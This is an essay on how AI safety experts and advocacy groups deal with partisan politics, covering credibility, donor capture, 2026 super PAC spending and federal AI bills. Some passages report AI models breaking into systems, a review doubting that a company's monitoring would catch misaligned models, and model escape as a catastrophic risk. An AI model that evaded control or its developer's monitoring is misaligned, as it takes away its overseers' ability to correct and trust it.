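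Individual members' opinions can still damage an institution's credibility. In 2006 Pielke asked Frank Press, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, why it had never studied Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. Press replied that about 60 percent of its members had signed a petition against the program, so he believed politicians would have dismissed any report it produced. Press was relying on his memory of events two decades earlier, and the Academy might have avoided the subject anyway. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment did study missile defense, and conservatives accused it of bias.

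The AI safety community also likes open letters. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not support any bill or party, so a government office could hire its signatories without seeming to have prejudged a law. Avoiding that appearance would be harder if a letter endorsed a bill or candidate, especially if most of the country's qualified testers had signed it.

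Many scientists object that staying silent also favors one side. If a government is about to let companies release dangerous models, experts who keep quiet make it easier for the government to go ahead. An honest broker still has to decide which options to list, and leaving a pause in development off the list could matter as much as arguing against one. Some people add that scientists have a moral duty to use whatever influence they have.

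*Science Shouldn't Be Political* argues that such reasons rarely justify the loss of trust, except when political involvement would benefit science more than the lost trust would harm it. This exception counts only benefits to science, whereas someone who expects a catastrophe would gladly give up some of the public's trust to prevent it. But Zhang's experiment suggests that an endorsement would have persuaded almost nobody, so it would be a poor trade even for someone who cares only about preventing the catastrophe.

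The objection is stronger for findings. Voters have plenty of other advice on how to vote, so a researcher who says nothing about candidates withholds very little, but one who says nothing about a dangerous test result may be withholding something that nobody else knows. Republican officials may treat the result as a partisan attack, and some of the research by Alabrese and colleagues supports that fear. In one test, Republicans gave lower ratings to economists who shared research that clashed with Republican views. An expert can reduce this damage, but not eliminate it, by reporting results that suit Republicans just as readily.

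### Warnings that do not come true

An expert can avoid party politics and still lose credibility by warning of something that doesn't happen. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the full model that November, having seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. OpenAI had warned of a possible danger rather than predicted a disaster, but critics have cited the episode as a false alarm ever since.

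Warnings about catastrophes are especially likely to look like false alarms, because most of them concern events that probably won't happen soon. Suppose an expert says there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and a skeptic says 0.1 percent. Even if the expert is right, there is about a 95 percent chance that the first five years will pass without one. After those five years, a legislator who at first found the two equally believable should favor the skeptic by only 51 to 49. A politician who has heard the same warning the whole time will probably lose more confidence in the expert than that.

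Successful warnings have a similar problem. After governments restricted the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, the worst forecasts did not come true, and people who never saw the predicted damage may wonder whether it was ever likely. If compulsory tests stopped a terrorist from getting a model's help with a pathogen, perhaps nobody would ever find out.

Experts can partly protect themselves by also making smaller forecasts that others can check within a year or two. A researcher who had predicted in 2024 that AI models would break out of their test environments would have had a much easier meeting with a senator in late 2026. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists differ mainly in their forecasts, so a record of correct forecasts is more relevant to their disagreement than better wording. Listeners also have a reason to take that record seriously because the forecasts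 could have been proved wrong.

Tailoring makes this problem worse when it adds forecasts that the expert isn't qualified to make. Engagious' sequence opens with jobs because voters already worry about them, but an expert on pathogens may know little about employment. If that expert tells Democrats that AI will soon put millions of people out of work, and it doesn't, they will have good reason to doubt the warning about pathogens too.

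## Capture by a party, a company or a donor

An adviser is *captured* when their conclusions or agenda serve the party, company or donor they depend on. This can happen without bribes or lies, because an expert can report every finding accurately and still spend a career on questions that suit whoever pays for the research. A group that gets all its money from an AI company, for example, might do excellent work on making that company's models safer and never ask whether the company should be building them.

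An adviser whose views shift when the sponsor's interests do, or who has never published anything that cost the sponsor money, shows stronger evidence of capture than one who merely agrees with the sponsor. Agreement doesn't prove capture, since donors look for people who already agree with them. An adviser may depend on a sponsor for money, a job or private information. A movement with many supporters can also become dependent on a party that knows those supporters will never vote for the other one.

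### Votes that a party can take for granted

In *Uneasy Alliances* (1999), the political scientist Paul Frymer called this dependence on one party "electoral capture." It arises when a group votes overwhelmingly for one party and the other party makes no serious effort to win it over. The group's leaders can't credibly threaten to leave, so their party can neglect the group while it courts undecided voters, particularly if those voters dislike the group. Frymer's main case was Black Americans, whom Republicans took for granted in the late nineteenth century and Democrats a century later.

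The environmental movement is a useful comparison because it once had support in both parties. In 1970 the Senate passed the Clean Air Act by 73 votes to 0, and a Republican president signed it. In recent years the League of Conservation Voters, which scores members of Congress on environmental votes, has typically given Democrats more than 90 points out of 100 and Republicans fewer than 15.

Frymer's theory predicts that the Democrats would then neglect environmentalists, and in 2010 they did. The House had passed a limit on carbon emissions in 2009, but Senate leaders, who had spent much of their effort on health care, dropped it without a vote. The theory was less accurate in 2022, when a Democratic Congress passed roughly $370 billion in spending and tax credits for energy and climate without one Republican vote. Environmentalists were unlikely to become Republicans, but they could abstain,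 give less money or vote for a minor party. In 2000 nearly 100,000 people in Florida voted for the Green candidate, Ralph Nader, and George W. Bush carried the state by 537 votes.

Environmentalists had won a great deal from Democrats, but their dependence on one party left them unable to protect it after Republicans took control of Congress and the White House in 2025. Republicans ended or shortened many of the tax credits. Some Republicans whose districts had new factories objected, but most of them voted for the law anyway.

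Frymer's theory fits AI safety groups less well, because they have hardly any votes for a party to take for granted. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as their most important issue. The AI safety community offers politicians expertise and money, and it can take both to either party.

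Even so, a party can put its own election plans ahead of what its allies want. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that House Democrats signaled strong opposition to a federal AI bill known as GAAIA because they were reluctant to give Republicans a win before the midterms. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly skeptical too. Some AI safety advocates thought the bill was worth supporting despite its drawbacks. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued that it would start building the federal capacity needed to govern AI, and that waiting for a Democratic Congress to pass something better would lose time.

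The Democrats may still pass an AI safety law. Hashim expects one requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass early in 2027, partly because large majorities reduce the party's need to compromise. In that case, the advocates who wanted GAAIA will have lost only months. If the new majority instead spends the year on hearings and electricity prices, AI safety groups that tied themselves to it will have little to bargain with.

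### Who paid for the 2026 campaign

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Gage lists $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

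Public First formed in response, to support stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, run its separate arms for the two parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists six Anthropic staff who also gave a total of $3.15 million directly to the super PACs. They included Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at the company and gave $400,000.

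Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together belong to the faction that worries more about who controls AI, and they mainly attacked candidates they considered too close to the industry.

| Network | Main known donors | General-election results, by Gage's account |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Won mostly in safe seats, lost three competitive races |
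| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | Four Democrats won; one Republican won and four lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, organizations of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |

By Gage's count, super PACs on the industry's side had reported spending $27.9 million by November 6, and those that wanted regulation had reported $44.4 million. Public First had spent at least $23.3 million of that $44.4 million before the general election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker with a higher combined total, $79 million. The committees' next reports were due on December 3, so these totals may rise.

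The largest fight was over one House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, ran in the June Democratic primary. According to Fortune (2026), groups that favored regulation spent $19 million to help Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Micah Lasher won. He had also campaigned on AI safety, but in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either. Lasher agreed with much of what Public First and the other groups that favored regulation wanted, but he saw them as an arm of Anthropic.

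Many of the advertisements appealed to party loyalty instead of discussing AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". This spending may make a legislator grateful, but it doesn't improve their understanding of model testing.

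### Why the results show so little

Campaign groups like to report their win rates, which are easy to inflate by backing favorites. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

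The AI networks' primary results have the same weakness. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come, and that Public First's only loss was Bores. In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. It lost its most expensive competitive race, for the Senate in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

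The Democrats Public First supported in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California won. Its Republicans lost two House races in Texas, one in Alabama and one in Florida, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only Republican it supported who won. A Democratic wave would have produced much the same results without Public First's spending, so they are weak evidence about whether backing both parties works.

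The results are very weak evidence of whether Public First's money helped its candidates. If, in a wave year, each of the four Democrats had an 80 percent chance of winning without help and each of the five Republicans had a 20 percent chance, all four Democrats and at most one Republican would win about 30 percent of the time. If the money added five percentage points to every candidate's chances, which would be a large effect for campaign spending, the same pattern would occur about 33 percent of the time.

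The attack groups' record of 11 defeats out of 11 is only a little more informative. It covers 10 candidates, because Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, and nine of them were Republicans. The national wave can't easily explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed.

Public First also backed both parties to make legislators in each feel responsible for AI safety, but nobody can judge whether that worked until the new Congress votes. The wave has made it harder because most of the network's allies in office are now Democrats. Public First set out to avoid depending on one party, but it may end up doing so.

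### Whom a safety rule would help

People also accuse AI safety advocates of serving the companies that already lead the industry. Economists use the term regulatory capture for rules that end up benefiting the firms they are supposed to restrain. Rules can have this effect partly because compliance often costs about the same for a small firm as for a large one. A required test costing $5 million would take a tenth of the revenue of a startup earning $50 million a year, but a thousandth of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion.

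The advocates can be sincere and still help the larger company. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle compared such alliances to the one between Baptists and bootleggers, who both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists wanted people to drink less, and the bootleggers wanted the legal shops to close.

In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying for AI fellows who worked in Congress and federal agencies. Much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of research on catastrophic AI risk and had earlier given $30 million to OpenAI. Critics worried that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms and toward licensing rules that would protect OpenAI and Anthropic.

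Horizon replied that it did not promote any particular policy. Congressional offices choose their own fellows, and scientific societies have sent scientists to Congress on similar terms for decades. These points are fair but don't fully answer the criticism. If the program selects people who already think a certain problem matters most, a donor doesn't need to instruct them. Fellows will also need another job in a year or two, and many jobs in the field depend on the same foundation.

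In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported exempting smaller developers and had no reason to harm startups, which were among its most important customers. The main duties in the California law that Anthropic had endorsed apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

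The exemption is a good reply to the claim that safety laws crush startups. Leading the Future's donor list is another, because OpenAI's president would be unlikely to pay to stop rules that protected OpenAI. But Anthropic can benefit in other ways. It already spends money on safety tests, and a law would make its rivals do the same. It also sells itself as the careful company, so public worry about AI may help it compete. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics make the same charge against Public First.

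A company's interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad, and legislators would do better to look at what the rule requires. If Anthropic supports a rule that would also delay its own models, that support is unlikely to be a business strategy. A rule deserves more suspicion if Anthropic already meets it and only its competitors would have to change.

Jobs and shares may influence researchers more than campaign money does. In 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the report, but some former employees had kept quiet until then. Amodei has written that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Some of that money will probably go to AI safety groups, which would then benefit whenever Anthropic's share price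 rose, even if no one at the company asked them for a favor.

### Judging a company from its own evidence

The non-profit evaluator METR has tried to avoid depending on AI companies for money. It says it takes no payment from them for evaluating their models, though it has used free access they provided. It still depends on them for evidence, because only the company can show how its newest model behaves when used internally.

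In October 2026 METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those with aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

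The published version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that had led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A senator who reads METR's review learns that the missing material contains something worrying, but can't learn what it is or judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. The senator has to trust METR, which in turn has to trust that Anthropic showed it the material that mattered.

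The review is good evidence against the crudest form of capture, because METR publicly criticized Anthropic, a company whose cooperation it needs. METR later published a report on the company, which Irwin and colleagues summarize. It estimated that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic had doubled in a year, largely because AI was speeding up the company's own work. An outsider could hardly have made that estimate without inside information.

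Subtler effects are harder to rule out. A reviewer who hopes to return next year might use milder wording or accept a narrower question, and readers wouldn't know. Companies also learn from how others are treated. Anthropic let a critic in and got unflattering headlines, while a company that shares nothing avoids such criticism. If legislators judge companies by their reviews, they may punish the most open one.

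### Remedies and their limits

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Public First Action lists transparency as its top AI policy issue, but it passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs from donors it did not name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. That money must have come from donors other than Anthropic, which had earmarked its first $20 million so that the group couldn't use it to influence federal elections. By the end of June the nonprofit said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million of that by then, so the public can't easily identify the sources of most of the money.

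Leading the Future named the donors to its super PACs but was less open about where the money went. The Campaign Legal Center, which monitors election spending, alleged in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission that two of its arms had sent more than 90 percent of their spending to two Delaware corporations whose listed addresses were mail centers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) puts the sum at more than $10 million. The Intercept later counted more than $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

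Full disclosure would let a legislator see that a witness's employer depends on one company's money and discount the testimony accordingly, but it would not end that dependence. Listeners may also discount evidence too heavily. For example, a Republican might dismiss a sound test result because an Anthropic researcher gave money to the group that published it.

Mixed funding makes a group less dependent on any one donor. A group that gets a third of its money from a foundation, a third from government and a third from small donors can survive the loss of any one source, so it can risk offending each of them occasionally. But having several donors doesn't provide much independence if they all made their money from the same company or belong to the same movement. Many funders of work on catastrophic AI risk, for example, belong to effective altruism. The party in power can also withdraw government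 grants.

A law could also give auditors the right to see a company's evidence, which the White House accord does not. In Britain a company's financial auditor may inspect its accounts at any time, and managers commit an offense if they knowingly mislead the auditor. A similar law for AI companies would help organizations like METR most, because a company could no longer punish a harsh review by refusing the next one.

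A right of access wouldn't be enough if companies still chose and paid their auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen could see the books of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and still approved the accounts. Enron had paid it about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work in 2000. A public body could choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, but the auditors would then need protection from officials who might want to soften a finding. Critics fear the White House could soften findings at the federal testing center. Legislators would also have to decide what auditors may publish. METR had already seen the examples that Anthropic withheld, and a right of access would not have let it publish them.

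Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, proposed a more drastic remedy in an October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. People who resign no longer need their employer's approval and can testify without a company lawyer reading the statement first, although confidentiality agreements may still restrict what they reveal. If they also sell their shares, they no longer gain when the company's products succeed.

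Resigning doesn't solve the information problem and may make it worse. A researcher who leaves will soon know little more about the company's newest models than other outsiders do, and the colleagues who remain may be less inclined to object when managers want to release a dangerous model. Safety advocates who want careful companies in the lead, one side of a dispute Hiscott and Hendrycks describe, need careful people to work there. Those who want development to stop see the same employees as the industry's best publicity and would rather they left, so that legislators could hear from experts with no salary at stake.

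## Which AI risks drop out of partisan debate

Experts may neglect a risk because a sponsor doesn't want to hear about it or because voters aren't asking about it. A member of Congress who met an AI researcher in 2026 had probably received calls about data centers and children's chatbots, but few if any about engineered viruses. A researcher who wants to be invited back has a reason to talk about data centers and chatbots.

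If catastrophic risks drop out of partisan debate, it could be a serious setback for the AI safety community, which exists mainly to prevent very large harms. In 2026, these risks played little part in the election campaign, but they were the subject of several of the main AI bills in Congress.

### Harms that voters can see

People who live near a proposed data center can visit the site and may expect higher power bills. Workers may know someone who blames AI for a lost job. Parents can read what a chatbot told their child. Each can describe the problem to a reporter or a candidate.

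Very few voters have experienced the dangers that most worry the AI safety community. If a model evades its developer's control, the first signs will probably appear in the company's own records. Someone who uses a model to plan a biological attack will try to hide it. Companies also use powerful models internally, and the public may not know what those models can do. Specialists learn about these dangers mostly from tests, some of which are unpublished.

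Data centers also give politicians an opponent, because a candidate can attack the company that wants to build one without offending many voters. AI companies are the obvious opponents on loss of control too, but they are harder to attack there because several of their leaders have said they share the worry and want rules.

Politicians can also claim credit before the next election for stopping a data center, because a council can announce the rejection as soon as it votes. A legislator who gets a law passed on testing models for biological dangers can report only that no attack has happened, as was the case before the law. Job losses fall somewhere in between, because voters notice layoffs, but it is hard to prove that AI caused them, and neither party has a quick remedy.

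Warnings of human extinction have not moved people to sustained action, according to Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A stronger response to a message doesn't mean that the danger it describes is greater.

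### What voters reward after a disaster

The best-known evidence that voters undervalue prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in American counties for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control, and examined how each county's vote changed as federal spending there changed, allowing for national swings.

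The president's party did better in counties that received more relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.8 percentage points, and the party gained roughly one vote for every $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Preparedness was nevertheless a very good investment. When the government spent 1 percent more on it over two election cycles, damage in the next cycle fell by about 0.1 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, while two cycles of preparedness cost about $670 million, so an extra $6.7 million prevented about $49 million in damage, or roughly $7 for every dollar. Flood defenses also keep working after one cycle, although they wear out and later savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra allowed for both by counting each cycle's savings as about two thirds of the previous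 cycle's, which brought the total return to about $15 per dollar.

The margin of error around the $7 estimate runs from about $2 to $13. The government may also have funded the most urgent projects first, in which case the next dollar would achieve less. But even $2 would be a good return. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

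Despite the word "myopic" in the title, Healy and Malhotra's tests gave little support to the idea that voters were simply shortsighted. The results were similar when the researchers counted only spending in the year before the election, and voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government finished them within one presidential term. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, and gave no credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. A rebate on power bills resembles the spending they rewarded, but a safety test for AI models does not, because it benefits everyone a little and gives nobody money.

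Later research suggests that voters value disaster preparedness more than their votes imply. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who also concluded that legislators underestimate this support. This research and the voting evidence could both be right, since people can approve of a policy without choosing a president because of it. Polls on AI show the same gap, with large majorities supporting safety testing but very few voters calling AI their top issue.

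Americans who live in areas prone to wildfires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to pay for preparedness, so experience of disasters doesn't seem to increase support for it. A few minor AI accidents may therefore not persuade the public to invest in prevention. The comparison is limited, however, because nobody can calculate a return on AI safety tests without a record of past AI catastrophes.

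### How attention rises and fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how Americans tend to lose interest in public problems. At first, mostly experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and many people believe the country can solve it quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Some become discouraged or bored, and attention moves to another problem. Interest usually stays a little higher than it was before the alarm, partly because the agencies and programs created in the meantime often survive.

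Downs thought the public would most often lose interest in problems that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many others, and soon stop being exciting. He expected pollution to hold attention longer than most problems because people could see it and could blame a small group of wealthy polluters.

By Downs's reasoning, data centers should hold attention well, since power bills arrive every month and the companies are rich. Loss of control makes news when a model breaks into something, but between such events there are mostly technical reports to read, and many of the voters who might worry about it find AI useful. Downs described a pattern through examples, and his account doesn't predict how long a particular alarm will last. It does suggest that experts should use a period of alarm to establish offices and legal duties, because these can outlast the public's interest.

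### Ballot measures and bills

According to Gage, almost 20 of the 41 local measures on data centers in November 2026 were in Ohio, and the industry won only the one in Harwood, North Dakota. These results show how strongly voters felt about data centers, but not that they would have ignored catastrophic risks if asked. Local governments control land and building permits, so a town has no practical way to vote on whether an AI model should be allowed to help someone make a pathogen.

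Congress can legislate on both kinds of harm, so its proposals are a better test. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on July 23, is among the most detailed. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

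A summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon that the public could not get elsewhere;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
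- a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The bill's strictest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending. Licensed outside organizations would assess these companies continuously, according to BillTrack50. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill therefore covers biological misuse, loss of control and models that a company has not yet released, but it does not address electricity bills or jobs.

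The 2026 break-ins did far less harm than the bill's definition of a catastrophe requires. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is revising the bill, which she sponsored with California Republican Jay Obernolte. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) proposes that companies report near misses as well as serious incidents, and that independent evaluators work inside the largest companies. Under the proposal, the government could also order specific corrections or pause a model.

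Several other proposals deal with the most powerful systems. In September, Senate negotiators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that includes mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

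The Democrats' plans for 2027 are more mixed. Their subjects include power costs, independent testing and companies' liability for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The table lists ten of the main proposals from both parties.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | Aimed at catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
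| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Require audits and incident reports, allow emergency suspension of models | Yes |
| Federal AI evaluation program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Assess and monitor AI systems | Yes |
| "Kill switch" bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Require an off switch that a person can operate | Yes |
| Duty of care | Senate negotiators | Make developers show they are taking precautions | Yes |
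| Six-point framework | Cantwell (D) | Set mandatory standards and continuous testing | Yes |
| Superintelligence ban | Sanders (I) | Ban superintelligence, create a cabinet department | Yes |
| Liability bill | Trahan (D) | Clarify who is responsible when AI systems cause harm | Partly |
| Independent AI agency | El-Sayed (D) | Police AI developers | Depends on its mandate |
| Protection from power costs | Schumer (D) | Shield households from data centers' energy costs | No |
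| "Mega" data center bill | Landsman (D) | Combine rules on power costs, water use and secrecy | No |

Six of the ten federal bills target catastrophic risk, two might help with it, and two deal only with data centers. So catastrophic risks have not dropped out of federal legislation. The count is rough because journalists who cover AI regulation are more likely to notice bills on the most powerful models. It leaves out smaller bills, such as those on children's chatbots.

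The number of bills also matters less than which ones party leaders choose to pass. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to decide which bills the Senate votes on, has named protection from data centers' energy costs as a priority. A Democratic group preparing an AI agenda for the 2028 election is also starting from voters' concerns, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Trahan, by contrast, wants Congress to begin with catastrophic risk.

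The proposals somewhat support the "Secret Congress" argument for keeping public attention low. Three of the six proposals aimed at catastrophic risk have named sponsors from both parties, while the two data center proposals come from Democrats. But legislators can also easily postpone a subject few of their voters have asked about.

Lawmakers may also trade away protections against the risks of the most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on AI developers' audits, risk disclosures and incident reports, but leave states their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress passed a weak federal rule on the FRONTIER Act's terms, a state could still act against a harmful chatbot but might be unable to demand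 stricter audits of the most powerful models. Illinois, which already requires yearly independent audits of leading AI companies, could have less protection than it does now.

### What the break-ins changed

After the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly in September that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Over the following week, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the break-ins in a letter asking for a vote on their evaluation bill, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted the kill switch bill and privately suggested a bipartisan committee on AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, urged Congress to "act urgently" (ABC News, 2026, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act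 urgently' on AI*).

The main bills already existed, so the events mostly brought attention to earlier work by experts and legislators. The break-ins and the employees' warnings came so close together that it is hard to tell which had more effect.

Neither produced a law before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after election day. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" but signed the voluntary accord with the companies two weeks later.

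Attention in Congress lasted longer than the first headlines. In October, senior House Democrats asked five companies for details of their security practices and of cases in which their AI tools had acted in unintended ways. In December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) still linked the cyberattacks to fears that AI could escape human control. But three months is too short to show that Downs was wrong. The costs of regulation were also becoming clearer. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the election, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development.

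The break-ins probably drew more policy attention to some catastrophic risks than to others. The kill switch bill and the ban on superintelligence both respond to systems that people can't control. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes biological misuse, but none of the ten proposals is mainly about it, and no public incident has given experts on biological misuse a similar chance to influence policy. These experts may have the most to lose if Congress legislates only on dangers that have recently made news.

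A larger disaster could change this quickly. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Solender notes that Congress passed several large bipartisan laws in the two years after the Covid-19 pandemic began and rioters attacked the Capitol. But people who want to prevent a catastrophe can't wait for one, and a law written afterwards might focus on the kind of disaster that had just happened.

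### Whether one worry crowds out another

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, argues that people should generally be skeptical of claims that one AI concern distracts from another. A parent who distrusts an AI company because of a chatbot may be quicker to believe that it takes risks with more powerful models. Trahan's article is a small political example of this, since it begins with voters' rejection of data centers and then calls for a law on catastrophic risk.

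The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested a common complaint from the AI ethics community, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

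In two of the experiments, the headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline, and there was no drop in the larger third experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

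These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to warn about both immediate harms and catastrophe. They don't show whether attention to immediate harms reduces concern about catastrophe, the question that matters most for AI safety experts in a partisan debate. Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't report a test of this, although one group read only about immediate harms. The experiments also took place two years before the break-ins, so people might react differently now.

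Even a direct test on readers would leave out legislators. A survey participant can rate every AI harm nine out of ten, but a committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a party leader can bring only a few bills to a vote. In focus groups, talk of jobs and data centers led into catastrophic risks, which suggests that voters can be interested in both during one conversation. A senator could also be interested in both and still spend the year's last free week of floor time on electricity prices.

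## Neutrality, alliance and mixed strategies compared

Experts have at least five ways to work with a legislature whose parties may divide over AI. They can act as a neutral source and give both parties the same advice, or they can ally with one party. They can send each party a messenger it already trusts. They can work quietly on provisions that few people outside a committee will notice. Or they can divide the labor, with campaigners pressing politicians in public and technical experts advising them in private. Many groups mix these strategies, but money and staff are limited, and a reputation earned through one can rule out another.

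### What an alliance is worth

Neutrality and alliance are the easiest strategies to compare with numbers. Suppose a group's influence is the share of its main proposals that the government adopts. As an illustration, a neutral group might have an influence of 0.3 whoever is in power, while an allied group might have 0.7 when its party controls both Congress and the presidency and 0.05 otherwise.

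If the ally's party has a 25 percent chance of this unified control, the ally averages 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.21. The ally does better than the neutral group only if that chance is above about 38 percent. Neither party has had unified control nearly that often in recent decades. In the 34 years from 1993 to 2026, Democrats had it for six years and Republicans for about eight.

The result also depends on how much of the ally's work survives the next change of government. If opponents later reverse half of what the ally wins under unified control, its 0.7 falls to 0.35 and the threshold rises to about 83 percent.

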